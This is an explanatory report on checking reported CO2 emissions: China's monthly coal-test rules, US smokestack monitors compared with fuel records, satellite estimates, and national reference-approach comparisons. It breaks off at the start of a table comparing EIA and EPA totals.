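The ministry changed the reporting rules in the same month that it named the four firms. In its explanation of that year's reporting notice, China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment (2022) told power companies to follow a new procedure from April. Within 40 days of the end of each month, a plant must obtain a carbon test from an accredited laboratory and upload the report, along with its records of fuel use and electricity and heat output. It must keep the original records for at least five years. A plant that has no samples will therefore find out during the year rather than after it, and officials can ask questions while the coal may still be available.

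The laboratory must also report the same sample's calorific value, hydrogen, sulfur and moisture, so that officials can check the results against each other. The ministry's explanation doesn't give a numerical range for plausible results. One way to compare them is Dulong's formula, a nineteenth-century rule for estimating the heat in coal from its chemical composition:

gross heat in GJ per tonne = 33.8 × C + 144 × (H − O/8) + 9.4 × S

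The letters stand for the shares of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and sulfur in the coal by mass. The formula subtracts an eighth of the oxygen share from the hydrogen share, on the assumption that this much hydrogen is already combined with oxygen and gives off no heat. For ordinary bituminous coal, the calculated heat is usually within a few percent of the measured heat.

Suppose the example plant's coal is 61.9 percent carbon, 3.8 percent hydrogen, 8 percent oxygen and 1 percent sulfur, with 8 percent moisture. The formula gives 25.05 GJ per tonne. Subtracting about 1 GJ for the heat lost in water vapor leaves a net value of 24.0, which agrees with the measurement. If the operator lowers the reported carbon by a tenth, to 55.7 percent, and doesn't change the other figures, the calculated net value falls to 21.9. Coal with so little carbon shouldn't produce 24 GJ per tonne, so the official has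 a reason to ask for another test.

The comparison is much less useful against someone who tampers with the coal rather than the reported results. If a plant mixes one part crushed stone into nine parts coal, the sample's carbon and heat both fall by 10 percent, so the results remain consistent. An emissions calculation that uses carbon per tonne will be 10 percent too low. The invoice can reveal the tampering. If the seller charged for coal with 24 GJ per tonne, the sample will contain only 21.6. Overstating the moisture creates a similar mismatch.

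Sending the laboratory a sample of different coal is harder to detect. A plant that burns coal with 27.2 kg of carbon per GJ could submit a sample from another mine with 24.4 kg per GJ and the same heat per tonne. The laboratory would test it honestly, the results would be consistent with each other, and the heat would match the invoice. A forger who knows the formula can also invent a consistent set of numbers, and an error of 1 or 2 percent is too small for the formula to detect. In these cases, an inspector needs a sample whose origin the plant doesn't control.

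Later rules added more detailed instructions and a stronger legal basis. Guidelines that took effect in 2023 explain how to verify coal quantities, carbon content and calorific values, Xue reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In May 2024, the *Interim Regulations on the Administration of Carbon Emissions Trading* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, came into force. The ministry's own rules had limited the penalties it could impose, and SinoCarbon had expected a State Council regulation to allow harsher ones.

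### What local checks have found

In 2024, the monthly system covered 32 power companies in Chongqing. District officials checked each submission for completeness, and a city team then reviewed the technical details. According to the city environment bureau's notice on monthly data submissions for 2024, the city team found 286 problems and sent submissions back 203 times. Most of the problems were missing records or records that didn't support the reported figures. Two companies had to correct their submissions 14 times each.

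The number of problems fell from about 38 a month in January and February to 21 a month for the rest of the year. In those first two months, the city team found 75 problems at 19 of the 32 companies, according to the bureau's notice. Companies had probably become better at filing their paperwork. It is much less clear whether their carbon figures had become more accurate, because a forged test report with every page attached would pass a check for missing records.

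The district officials seem to have missed many problems at first. In January and February they found one, while the city team found 75 in the same submissions. The district officials found 64 over the following ten months.

Repeating the coal tests is a more direct check. In 2025, Chongqing planned to have its monitoring center test coal from each power company twice a year and from each cement company three times, according to the bureau's notice on comparing coal analyses. The center measures carbon, hydrogen, heat, sulfur, ash and moisture, and compares its results with the company's. This can reveal a careless laboratory or an altered report. But companies may choose to mail in the samples themselves, and one that sent the wrong coal to its own laboratory could send the same coal to the city. Power companies that mail their samples also know from the notice that they must send them in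 October and November. It would be harder to prepare for unannounced visits in which the center's staff took coal from the conveyor.

The incentive to cheat is growing in other industries. Steel, cement and aluminum companies first had to surrender allowances at the end of 2025, but they gained nothing by understating their emissions because the government had given them exactly enough allowances to cover their verified 2024 emissions. They could first face a real shortage in 2026, according to a review of the carbon market's first quarter by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics (2026). Allowances cost 79.54 yuan a tonne at the end of March. At that price, a plant with the example plant's emissions would gain about 37 million yuan a year by stating the carbon content 10 percent too low.

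## Comparing smokestack monitors with fuel records

A plant can lower its calculated emissions by sending the wrong coal to the laboratory, but that doesn't change the gas in its smokestack. A continuous monitor in the stack measures the carbon dioxide leaving the plant, without relying on a coal sample, an invoice or a heap survey. Large US coal plants must have one, according to EPA's *CAMD's Power Sector Emissions Data Guide*, and they send the hourly readings to the agency every quarter. They also report the coal they burn to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics office of the US Department of Energy. Most of the country's coal power therefore has two emissions figures, one measured in the stack and one calculated from the coal burned. At a single plant they can easily differ by 10 percent, and researchers have argued about which one is wrong.

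The plant's operator reports both figures, so a match doesn't rule out fraud. But for the two figures to match, an operator that hides a tenth of its coal from the EIA would also have to make the stack monitor read a tenth too low, which takes more work than altering fuel records.

### How a monitor calculates tonnes

The monitor measures how much gas flows up the stack and what share of it is carbon dioxide:

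carbon dioxide per hour = gas flow per hour × share of carbon dioxide × density of carbon dioxide

Suppose the example coal plant's stack is 8 m wide on the inside and the gas rises at 16 m per second. The flow is then 2.9 million cubic meters an hour. If 12 percent of the gas is carbon dioxide, which weighs about 1.66 kg per cubic meter at a stack temperature of 50 °C, the plant emits 577 t of carbon dioxide an hour. In 8,060 hours at that rate, it would emit 4.65 million t, the same total as from the coal records.

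If the gas really rose at 15 m per second, the monitor would overstate the year's emissions by about 290,000 t. A reading of 13 percent carbon dioxide when the true figure was 12 would overstate them by slightly more, but concentration is much easier to measure accurately.

Plants test the carbon dioxide monitor every day with gas from a cylinder of certified composition. The reading must be within 1 percentage point of the true value. This limit is loose because stack gas typically contains only 8 to 14 percent carbon dioxide, so the monitor could be off by 7 to 12 percent of the correct figure on any given day. Over a year, though, random daily errors mostly cancel. In *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (2013), Jeffrey Quick of the Utah Geological Survey calculated the effect for the plant with the fewest readings in his study, about 145 days' worth.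 Daily errors of 10 percent would leave an error of at most 0.8 percent (10 divided by the square root of 145) in its annual total. A leak that let air into the sample would lower every reading, so those errors wouldn't cancel, but Quick notes that the yearly or half-yearly audits readily find leaks.

### Why flow is harder to calibrate

Flow monitors have no calibration standard equivalent to the gas cylinder. To calibrate the example plant's flow monitor directly, someone would have to send a known flow of 2.9 million cubic meters of gas an hour up the stack.

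Most flow monitors use ultrasound. A sound pulse crosses the stack faster with the flow than against it, and the difference in travel time gives the average gas speed along that path. At least once a year, testers compare the monitor with a second instrument in a relative accuracy test audit. *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions* (Bryant, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), a workshop report from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, describes the usual procedure. Testers push a pitot probe into the stack, measure the gas speed at points along two perpendicular lines, and multiply the average speed by the stack's cross-sectional area to get the flow.

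The common type of probe, the S-probe, has one opening that faces the flow and one that faces away. Faster gas produces a larger pressure difference between them:

gas speed = calibration factor × √(2 × pressure difference / gas density)

Testers often assume a calibration factor of 0.84 instead of calibrating the probe, according to NIST (2017). If a probe's true factor is 0.80, assuming 0.84 overstates every speed by 5 percent.

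Swirl adds another error. Gas reaches the stack through bends and fans, so it often spirals as it rises. Gas moving at 20 degrees to the vertical travels about 6 percent faster along its path than it does upward, and only the upward speed counts toward emissions. S-probes also can't detect pitch, the tilt of the flow toward or away from the stack wall.

To measure these errors, NIST built a horizontal model stack 1.2 m wide, about a tenth of the diameter of a real one. NIST sends swirling air through the model at a flow rate known to within about 0.8 percent. It found that a typical S-probe audit overstated the flow by about 6 percent, while probes that measure speed in three dimensions were accurate to between 1 and 3 percent. According to NIST's project page, current methods can be wrong by 20 percent or more in heavy swirl.

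These errors carry over into the monitor's readings because the audit treats the probe as the reference. Bryant and colleagues point out that a monitor can agree with the same type of probe year after year while its readings are far from the true flow. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* reports that audit results from 2017 to 2021 were better than the rules require, and that most monitors gave valid data for over 99 percent of operating hours. This is good evidence that the monitors are reliable and agree with the probes, but it can't show whether the probes are accurate.

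More accurate equipment exists. In the model stack, two ultrasonic paths crossed in an X had an error of 1 percent, compared with 17 percent for a single path. NIST also developed a probe method that came within 1 percent of the reference and took a quarter as long as an S-probe method that corrects for swirl. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers was drafting a standard for EPA to adopt, according to EE Power's *NIST Develops 3D Measurement Device for Coal Plant Smokestack Emissions Audits*.

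EPA's rules also push the reported figures upward. If an audit shows that a monitor reads lower than the probe, the plant must scale its readings up, but it doesn't scale them down if the monitor reads higher. While a monitor is out of order, the plant must substitute values that probably overstate emissions, and these values increase with the length of the outage. EPA sensibly wants to prevent underreporting, but because of these rules, a monitor total somewhat above the fuel total isn't evidence of a mistake in the fuel records.

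### Quick's comparison of 210 coal plants

Quick compared the two figures for 210 US coal plants in 2009, choosing plants to minimize differences caused by anything other than measurement error. He included only plants whose fuel was more than 99 percent coal, because the two agencies treat wood and other biomass inconsistently. He left out plants that also sell heat, because the agencies divide the fuel between heat and electricity in different ways. He also excluded plants that ran at less than a tenth of their capacity, and four whose records implied that they used either more than 30 percent of their own electricity or a negative amount. He compared whole plants rather than individual boilers because the agencies don't always number boilers the same way, and because operators sometimes estimate the coal for each boiler instead of measuring it.

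The 210 plants made up about a third of US coal plants but generated more than two-thirds of the country's coal power. They emitted nearly 18 percent of all US greenhouse gases that year.

The monitor figures came from EPA. For the fuel figures, Quick multiplied the tonnes burned by the average heat content of the deliveries, then by a carbon dioxide factor for each plant. He calculated the factors using the method in his earlier paper, *Carbon dioxide emission factors for U.S. coal by origin and destination* (2010), which is based on where the coal came from. Oil, gas and other fuels added less than 0.7 percent at any plant.

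On average, the monitor figure was 0.7 percent below the fuel figure, so either method would give about the same total for the whole group. Individual plants varied much more, with about 95 percent falling within 10.8 percentage points (two standard deviations) of that average. For the example plant, 10.8 percentage points is half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide in either direction.

### Why Quick blamed the monitors

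A difference between two measurements doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, Quick divided both emissions figures for each plant by the electricity it generated. Big and small coal plants emit similar amounts per megawatt-hour (MWh), so dividing by generation removes the effect of plant size and makes the remaining differences easier to see.

The averages nearly matched, at 935 kg per MWh from the monitors and 941 kg from the fuel records. But the monitor figures varied more, with a standard deviation of 81 kg against 62 kg, or 30 percent higher. Real differences between plants, such as an old boiler or wet coal, should appear in both sets, so the extra spread probably comes from greater random measurement error in the monitors.

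Quick then drew a best-fit line through the plants twice, each time using one set to predict the other. The slopes are easiest to understand with pairs of plants:

- If two plants' fuel records differ by 100 kg per MWh, their monitors differ by about 101 kg on average. The slope is 1.01, so practically the whole difference in the fuel records shows up in the stack.
- If two plants' monitors differ by 100 kg per MWh, their fuel records differ by only about 60 kg on average. The slope is 0.60, and the other 40 kg is missing from the fuel records.

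Random error in the monitors would produce this pattern. Among the plants with the highest monitor readings, some really have high emissions, and others have a monitor that happens to read high. The fuel records don't share the monitors' errors, so they give figures closer to the average for those plants. Statisticians call the flattened slope attenuation bias. If the fuel records had contained most of the random error, the pattern in the slopes would have been reversed.

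The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the error comes from each set. If the errors in the two sets are random and independent, the sets correlate only because of real differences between plants. The correlation then implies that these differences account for about 60 percent of the variance in the monitor figures and practically all of it in the fuel figures, so almost all of the ±10.8 percent would come from the monitors. This conclusion depends on the errors being both random and independent, and critics disputed both assumptions.

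### Flow tests explain part of the error

Quick suspected the flow measurement and compared plants by the method they had used to certify it. About half had used several methods. Among the 112 that had used only one, the difference between monitor and fuel figures varied with the method.

Plants that used EPA's original procedure, Method 2, reported significantly more carbon dioxide than their fuel records indicated. The method tends to overstate gas flow because it ignores swirl and the slower gas near the stack wall. EPA had long known about this problem. It developed the method for sulfur dioxide monitors, and some plants then reported implausibly high sulfur emissions. EPA later introduced corrected versions. Plants that used either of two corrected versions reported significantly less carbon dioxide than their fuel records indicated, so the corrections may go too far at some stacks.

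Flow bias of this kind explained less than half of the monitors' extra spread. Quick couldn't identify the cause of the rest, but he suggested that the precision of the flow test itself might contribute. A plant tests its gas analyzer every day, and the daily errors average out, but it audits the flow only once or twice a year. If a tester's result is 5 percent too high and the plant adjusts the monitor to match, the error can stay in the data until the next audit.

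A flow error affects every pollutant's total, because the plant multiplies each concentration by the same gas flow. Comparing carbon dioxide totals with fuel records can therefore also reveal errors in sulfur dioxide totals, even though coal records can't show how much sulfur dioxide a filter removed. If a monitor's carbon dioxide total is 8 percent above the fuel figure because of the flow reading, its sulfur dioxide total is probably about 8 percent too high as well.

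### The error in the fuel figures

Quick also estimated how accurate the fuel-based figures could be. He listed the error in each measurement and considered which errors shrink when a plant repeats the measurement over many deliveries.

| Source of error | Size | Effect of more deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Scales that weigh the deliveries | ±0.25% per delivery | Shrinks |
| Taking and preparing the coal sample | ±1.0% per delivery, on average | Shrinks |
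| Measuring the heating value | ±1.0% per delivery, on average | Shrinks |
| Surveys of the coal heap | ±7.1% of the stock change | Stays the same |
| Carbon dioxide factor for the plant's coal | ±1.3% | Stays the same |

Quick treated these errors as independent. For a single delivery at a plant where stock changes account for 5 percent of the coal, they combine to about ±2.0 percent. Over 100 deliveries, the weighing, sampling and heating errors fall to a tenth of their size, and the total drops to about ±1.4 percent, almost all of it from the carbon dioxide factor.

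Across the 210 plants, the error ranged from ±1.3 to ±7.2 percent and averaged ±1.6 percent. The largest errors were at plants with large apparent stock changes. Quick didn't have the heap surveys, which the EIA collects but doesn't publish, so he used the gap between coal delivered and coal burned as the stock change. At some plants, part of that gap was probably coal that arrived through a terminal or transfer station and was missing from the delivery data.

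His estimate of the error in the stock change looks too small for plants with large coal piles. He assumed that each survey is accurate to ±5 percent and combined two surveys to get ±7.1 percent of the change in stock. But a survey's error grows with the size of the pile, even if the stock barely changes. The example plant starts the year with 200,000 t and ends with 150,000 t, so survey errors of 5 percent combine to 12,500 t. That is a quarter of the 50,000 t change but only 0.6 percent of the coal burned, so correcting the estimate would raise the plant's total error only slightly.

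Quick called his figures minimum errors because they leave out several biases. A surveyor may misjudge the ground level beneath the coal heap. Nobody calibrates a coal sampler against a known standard, and the sales contract determines how often anyone checks it. Some plants remove acid gases with minerals that release carbon dioxide. Omitting this carbon dioxide made the fuel figures too low by 0.4 percent on average and 3.2 percent at most. Ignoring unburned carbon in the ash made them too high by an estimated 0.3 to 4.4 percent. Neither error is large enough to explain a spread of ±10.8 percent.

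Measuring the carbon in every delivery would improve the fuel figures most. Quick estimated that it would reduce the average error from ±1.6 to ±1.0 percent. The laboratories already had the coal samples, so testing all of the roughly 23,300 deliveries in 2009 at $200 each would have cost about $4.7 million. He also proposed combining the two records by scaling the hourly monitor readings so that they add up to the annual fuel figure. This would keep the monitor's hourly detail and correct its total.

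### Gurney's objections

In 2014, Kevin Gurney, an atmospheric scientist then at Arizona State University, and two colleagues challenged Quick's conclusion in a letter to the journal. They argued that more variation doesn't necessarily mean more error, because nobody knows how much the plants' true emissions vary. The monitors might capture real differences that don't show up in the fuel records.

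Quick replied that the differences between the two figures followed a bell curve centered near zero, which he took as clear evidence of random error. This evidence is weaker than he suggested, because a single year of data from many plants can form the same curve even if one plant's monitor always reads 8 percent high and another's always reads 8 percent low. His own finding about the flow tests suggests that at least some of the errors persist.

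The letter also objected to dividing by electricity generation, because the generation figures came from the same EPA data set as the monitor readings. Quick repeated the calculation with EIA generation figures and got the same result, which answers that objection well.

Gurney's group preferred comparing the logarithms of the annual totals, which makes the difference between the two slopes disappear. Quick objected that the logarithms differed by only ±0.7 percent and so no longer represented the original differences. But he got that number by dividing the difference between two logarithms by the logarithms, a ratio with no physical meaning. The better objection is that plants differ enormously in size. When one plant emits 20 times as much as another, a 10 percent error hardly changes the slope, so both slopes come out near 1 whichever record contains the error.

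Gurney and colleagues argued again in 2015, this time that the monitors could be perfectly accurate while the fuel records varied randomly around the true emissions. Quick answered that the two sets of figures were too strongly correlated for that, with a probability below 0.1 percent. His statistic only rules out fuel figures that have no connection with the monitor readings. But random variation around the true values would have made the fuel figures more spread out than the monitor figures, and they were less spread out, which counts against the critics' argument.

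If the monitors are right, the fuel records must understate real differences between plants. A plant that emits 100 kg per MWh more than average would appear only about 60 kg above average in its coal records. This could happen if many operators estimated their coal use from the electricity they sold and an assumed efficiency, but nobody in the exchange showed that they did.

Quick's second reply included a new test. If the monitors have random errors, those errors should partly cancel at plants with several monitors, bringing the monitor total closer to the fuel figure. He found this pattern among 173 plants. It is probably his best evidence, though plants with several monitors tend to be larger and may also keep better coal records.

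The critics had a stronger objection to the error budget. They pointed out that no independent data showed whether plants achieve the accuracy Quick assumed for their scales and surveys. He responded by assuming much larger errors, 5 percent for delivery weights and 15 percent for heap surveys. The average fuel error rose only to ±2.7 percent, and the error he attributed to the monitors fell from ±10.6 to ±10.4 percent. So his result doesn't depend much on those two assumptions, but it could still be wrong if the coal records contain a large error that he didn't list.

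### Results from larger groups of plants

Quick's narrow selection makes the two records look more consistent than they are across the power industry. Ackerman and Sundquist compared the two records for 2,900 plants of all kinds in 2004 in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (2008). Gurney returned to the subject in *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (2016), which covered 2001 to 2009. Quick and Eric Marland then tried to correct the known errors at 1,065 plants in *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019).

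| Study | Plants | Overall difference | Difference at single plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Sundquist, all plants | 2,900 in 2004 | EPA total 3.5% higher | 16.9% on average |
| Ackerman and Sundquist, plants with only stack monitors | 828 in 2004 | EPA total 1.4% higher | 16.6% on average |
| Quick | 210 in 2009 | Monitors 0.7% lower on average | Within about ±10.8% for 95% of plants |
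| Gurney and colleagues (2016) | US plants, 2001–2009 | Median below 3% | Over 6% in a month at nearly half, over 13% at a fifth |
| Quick and Marland | 1,065 in 2013 | Not given here | Over 20% at some plants they couldn't correct |

The single-plant figures use different measures. If Quick's differences follow a bell curve, ±10.8 percent corresponds to an average difference of about 4.3 percent, roughly a quarter of what Ackerman and Sundquist found at plants with stack monitors. Ackerman and Sundquist included gas plants and plants that sell heat, which Quick excluded. Gurney's monthly figures are also likely to vary more than annual ones, since a survey of the coal heap or a late delivery record can shift recorded coal from one month to another.

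Ackerman and Sundquist found large differences that weren't caused by instruments. At plants that burn wood, waste and other unconventional fuels, the EPA figure was on average 33 percent lower than the EIA figure, mainly because the EPA counted emissions from biomass as zero and the EIA apparently didn't. At plants that had monitors on some units and calculated emissions for others, the EPA figure was on average almost 22 percent higher. At about a fifth of those plants it was roughly double the EIA figure or more, and Ackerman and Sundquist couldn't explain why.

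The most useful comparison for an inspector may be the one that used no monitors. For 898 plants that didn't sell heat, both agencies calculated emissions from the same EIA fuel records, yet their results differed by 1.9 percent on average. The choice of conversion factors alone can produce a difference of that size, without any measurement error.

The studies disagree most about which data set is wrong. Quick concluded in 2013 that most of the error at coal plants came from the monitors. Gurney's 2016 study concluded that it isn't possible to tell whether one data set is wrong or both are, and it found differences that don't follow the bell curve Quick had relied on. Quick and Marland later found errors in both data sets. They corrected the fuel figures for poor emission factors, acid-gas minerals and biomass, and the monitor figures for boilers missing from EPA's data. They couldn't make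 an objective correction at about 11 percent of plants, where the problems included missing boilers, mixed-up plant identities and probable reporting errors. Random error remained after the corrections.

These findings are partly compatible. At a well-documented coal plant, Quick's evidence favors the fuel figure. Among a thousand mixed plants, a very large residual may well be a clerical problem, so an inspector should check that both records cover the same boilers and fuels before asking about the flow meter.

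Gurney thought the differences were too large for climate policy. "You can't implement and enforce a policy with that type of error," he said in ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016). His study found that in a third of states, the two records differed by more than 10 percent of the emissions reduction called for by the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era program that gave each state a target. Johnson, Shinder and colleagues (2016), in *NIST Programs to Advance Accurate, Internationally-Recognized Stack Emissions Measurements*, cite the gap between monitor and fuel data as a reason to improve flow measurement. NIST also uses a carbon balance in its own tests. It burns a measured amount of natural gas in its fire laboratory and compares the expected carbon dioxide with what instruments measure in the exhaust duct.

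A plant's own history may be a better guide than the spread across the industry. If a monitor has read 7 percent above the fuel figure for five years, another 7 percent difference is probably the same flow error. If the monitor suddenly reads 3 percent below the fuel figure, the inspector can first check for a new flow audit that would explain the change, then look for missing emissions.

### Satellites as a third measurement

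Satellite records don't come from the plant's operator, so in principle they could help show whether the smokestack monitor or the fuel record is right when the two disagree. In *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of estimates from Climate Trace, a coalition that estimates emissions from individual sites around the world. For some power plants, Climate Trace uses machine learning on satellite images of water vapor plumes to estimate how hard the plant is running, then calculates its carbon dioxide emissions from that.

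Gurney and colleagues compared these estimates with Vulcan, their own US data set, which combines EPA and EIA data. Across 65 plants whose 2019 emissions Climate Trace had estimated from plumes, the average difference was only −1.1 percent. But the standard deviation was 46 percent, and the estimates for only 28 plants were within 20 percent of Vulcan's. Estimates this uncertain can't resolve a 10 percent disagreement between a monitor and a coal ledger, but they could help expose a plant that reports almost no emissions while steam rises from it all year.

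Climate Trace's estimates for the other 1,726 plants in the comparison were much less accurate. It multiplied each plant's maximum output by the national average rate of use for plants burning the same fuel. The estimates were 50 percent too low on average, and only 151 were within 20 percent of Vulcan's figure, mostly because individual plants run far more or far less than the average.

Where EPA and EIA data cover the same generating unit, Gurney's group uses EPA's in Vulcan, which for coal means the stack monitor. Quick's results suggest that EIA's data would be the better choice for annual totals. The group puts the 95 percent range for its power plant figures at 19.5 percent below to 10.4 percent above the estimate, so even a data set built from the best US records leaves considerable uncertainty about a single plant's emissions.

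## Comparing national emissions with the energy balance

Statisticians can calculate a carbon balance for a whole country in the same way as for a single plant. They count fuel produced and imported in place of coal deliveries, and exports in place of resales. Most governments already collect these figures for their energy balance, a yearly account of fuel produced, traded, stored, transformed and consumed.

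Countries can calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from these statistics in two ways. The sectoral approach adds up the fuel burned in power stations, factories, vehicles, homes and every other sector. The reference approach uses the total supply of fuel, regardless of who burned it. Countries use the sectoral figure in their reported total and the reference figure to check it.

### From fuel supply to carbon dioxide

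The reference approach begins with apparent consumption:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − additions to stock

International bunkers are the fuel that ships and aircraft take on for international journeys. Countries report those emissions separately from their national totals.

Production covers only fuels extracted from the ground, such as crude oil, coal and natural gas, because adding the gasoline refined from that crude would count the same carbon twice. Trade in gasoline does count, because exported gasoline takes carbon out of the country. A country that exports more gasoline than it imports can therefore have a negative apparent consumption of gasoline. In the US in 2022, this negative consumption reduced the 2,413 million t of carbon dioxide calculated for crude oil by 94 million t.

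EPA's *IPCC Reference Approach for Estimating CO2 Emissions from Fossil Fuel Combustion* (2024) contains the full US calculation for that year. In the table, the energy figures are converted to gigajoules:

| Step | US in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Fuel produced | 87.48 billion GJ |
| Imports | +22.66 billion GJ |
| Exports | −29.28 billion GJ |
| Fuel drawn from stocks | +1.55 billion GJ |
| International bunkers | −1.44 billion GJ |
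| Fuel counted under industrial processes, less fuel used in US territories | −0.73 billion GJ |
| **Apparent consumption** | **80.24 billion GJ** |
| Carbon dioxide if all the carbon reached the air | 5,082 million t |
| Carbon stored in products | −247 million t |
| Fossil carbon in burned municipal waste | +12 million t |
| **Reference approach total** | **4,847 million t** |
| **Sectoral approach total** | **4,803 million t** |

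EPA converts energy to carbon dioxide as in the calculation for the coal plant. It assumes all the carbon oxidizes unless it is stored in a product. Asphalt and plastics hold most of the stored carbon. EPA assumes asphalt keeps all its carbon, several raw materials for chemicals keep 72 percent, and lubricants keep 9 percent.

The UN's version of the calculation is simpler. It excludes all the carbon in fuel used as a raw material, in lubricants, and in the coke and coal that smelters use to strip oxygen from metal ore. This can create a gap between the reference and sectoral figures even if every record is correct. If a chemical plant produces heat by burning waste gas left over from its raw material, the emissions may appear only in the sectoral figure. The reference approach also has no term for captured carbon dioxide, so countries that capture some have to make the comparison before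 subtracting it.

### The threshold for an explanation

The usual way to express the gap is as a percentage of the sectoral figure:

gap = (reference figure − sectoral figure) / sectoral figure

The gap has the opposite sign from the residual at the coal plant. A positive gap means more carbon entered the economy than the sectors appear to have burned, so the reported emissions may be too low. The US gap for 2022 was +0.9 percent.

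Countries report their emissions under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. For many years, its reporting tables included a request to explain any difference in carbon dioxide above 2 percent, according to GHG Management Institute's *CRF Tables*. Under the Paris Agreement, the threshold is now 5 percent, as stated in a footnote to the new reporting table. UNFCCC (2023) tells trainee reviewers to check that countries explain larger differences.

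The Paris rules in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) require countries to use the IPCC's 2006 manual. But they only recommend comparing emissions with the energy balance, using "should" instead of "shall". Reviews are meant to be non-punitive, so a country with an unexplained gap gets a recommendation to investigate it. One exercise in the UNFCCC's course describes a country that had already received this recommendation and still hadn't explained the gap.

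For the US, the old threshold was about 96 million t of carbon dioxide and the new one is about 240 million t, equal to the emissions of 50 plants like the example. The change does not affect the US total, because the gap was between −0.7 and +1.4 percent in all 13 years that EPA lists between 1990 and 2022. It would matter if reviewers looked at petroleum alone, where the gap exceeded 2 percent in eight of those years but never exceeded 5 percent.

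### Errors that offset each other

A small gap in the total can hide larger gaps for individual fuels. UN reviewers found this in New Zealand's figures for 2004, which appear in GHG Management Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand (Example)*:

| Fuel | Gap in carbon dioxide | Gap in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | +0.9% | +9.9% |
| Solid | −4.4% | +25.9% |
| Gas | +7.4% | +35.8% |
| All fuels | +1.4% | Not given |

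The total was within the 2 percent threshold even though gas was far outside it. To see how this can happen, suppose liquid fuels produce 55 percent of a country's emissions, solid fuels 20 percent and gas 25 percent. New Zealand's gaps for these fuels would then add +0.5, −0.9 and +1.9 percentage points respectively, for a total gap of about +1.5 percent.

Gaps for individual fuels have also offset each other in the US. In 2000, EPA's reference figure was 63 million t below the sectoral figure for coal, 47 million t above it for petroleum and 6 million t above it for gas, so the overall gap was only −0.2 percent. The coal gap was negative and the gas and petroleum gaps were positive in every year listed. Random mistakes would change sign from year to year, so these gaps probably come mostly from lasting differences in definitions or data collection.

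Reviewers also need to compare the difference in energy between the two approaches with the difference in carbon dioxide. For 2022, the US reference approach showed 2.0 percent less petroleum energy than the sectoral approach but 1.6 percent more carbon dioxide from petroleum, so its emissions per unit of petroleum energy were almost 4 percent higher. EPA considers the reference approach less reliable for petroleum because it starts from crude oil, while US statisticians concentrate on measuring the energy in refined products.

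New Zealand's gaps were much larger for energy than for carbon dioxide. A likely reason is that the energy comparison included fuel used as a raw material, since the country makes methanol from natural gas and uses coal in steelmaking. The reviewers recommended more work to reconcile the two methods.

Reviewers found that mistake in Ukraine's figures for 2004. Apparent consumption included raw materials and other non-energy uses, while the sectoral figure covered fuel that was burned. The gap was 40.5 percent in energy and 11.0 percent in carbon dioxide, according to GHG Management Institute's *Review Report for Ukraine*. Correcting the comparison would still leave a difference, which the reviewers thought might come from mistakes in the statistical forms. They also found that some of Ukraine's figures, including its jet fuel use, differed significantly from those it had sent to the International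 Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics from governments.

A large gap sometimes points to missing emissions. In a case from the UNFCCC's course, a country's apparent consumption was 21 percent above its sectoral consumption for both solid and liquid fuels, and 5 percent above it for gas. When the reviewers asked, the country confirmed that the sectoral data left out fuel used by certain companies. The mines, importers and refineries had evidently reported fuel that the surveys of users did not cover.

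The error can also be in the reference figure. In another exercise, a country's reference approach gave negative total emissions, which is impossible. The country had excluded 98.6 percent of its crude oil, as if all of that oil had become lubricants and paraffin wax. A reviewer can't use such a calculation as a check until the country corrects it.

### Why oil exporters have large gaps

A country can report its emissions honestly and still fail the comparison, as Norway's case shows. Norway exports most of the oil and gas it produces, so its apparent consumption is a small difference between two large numbers. In 1998, it produced 146.2 million t of crude oil, imported 2.1 million t, exported 134.4 million t and drew 0.3 million t from stocks. That left an apparent consumption of 14.1 million t, much of which was later exported as gasoline and diesel.

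If the production figure were 1 percent too high, apparent consumption would rise by 1.5 million t, or 10 percent. The reference approach would then show an extra 4.6 million t of carbon dioxide, equal to almost 15 percent of Norway's emissions from burning fuel that year. In a country that imports all its oil and burns it at home, a 1 percent error in imports would change estimated oil emissions by only about 1 percent.

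Norway calculated its sectoral figure without this subtraction, using domestic sales reported by oil companies and the amount of gas burned reported by the operators of oil and gas fields. The authorities checked the gas figures in detail because they also used them to charge a carbon tax. Rypdal (2001), in *CO2 Emission Estimates for Norway*, therefore had high confidence in the sectoral approach and looked for the problem in the reference approach.

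She found that Norway's national statistical office had sent one set of energy data to the IEA while Norway used another for its reference approach. She switched the calculation to the IEA data and reviewed the other inputs. Several problems could have contributed to the gap:

- The aviation bunker figure sent to the IEA covered all fuel sold to aircraft, including fuel for domestic flights. Using it would have removed the domestic flights' emissions from the reference figure.
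- The carbon content of crude oil had received little attention because the sectoral approach didn't use it. Norway's main refinery suggested a value within 1.6 percent of the IPCC default, but even that small change moved the result by about 0.7 million t of carbon dioxide.
- Some liquids from gas processing could fall under crude oil, natural gas liquids or petroleum products, so it was easy to count them twice.
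- The supply and use of fuel in the energy balance didn't match. In 1998, the mismatch was equivalent to more than 3.5 million t of carbon dioxide.

Norway also used the gross heating value for natural gas, while the IEA used the net heating value. Rypdal didn't expect this to create a false gap as long as each energy figure was paired with a carbon content on the same basis.

After her changes, the gap was 0.3 percent in 1998 but 7.6 percent in 1999. She suggested that revisions to the statistics might explain the jump. Norway would have had to explain the 1999 gap even under today's looser threshold. But the gap is weak evidence of hidden emissions, because ordinary errors in production or export data could easily produce it.

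### Why two US agencies publish different totals

Two official emissions totals can also differ because they cover different fuel. From 2018 to 2022, EIA's total for US energy-related carbon dioxide was 2.6 to 3.5 percent above EPA's. The difference in 2022 was 123 million t, as much as 26 example plants emit. In a joint report with EPA, EIA (2025) traced it to the following causes:

| Adjustment to EIA's 2022 total | Million t of carbon dioxide |
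|---|---|
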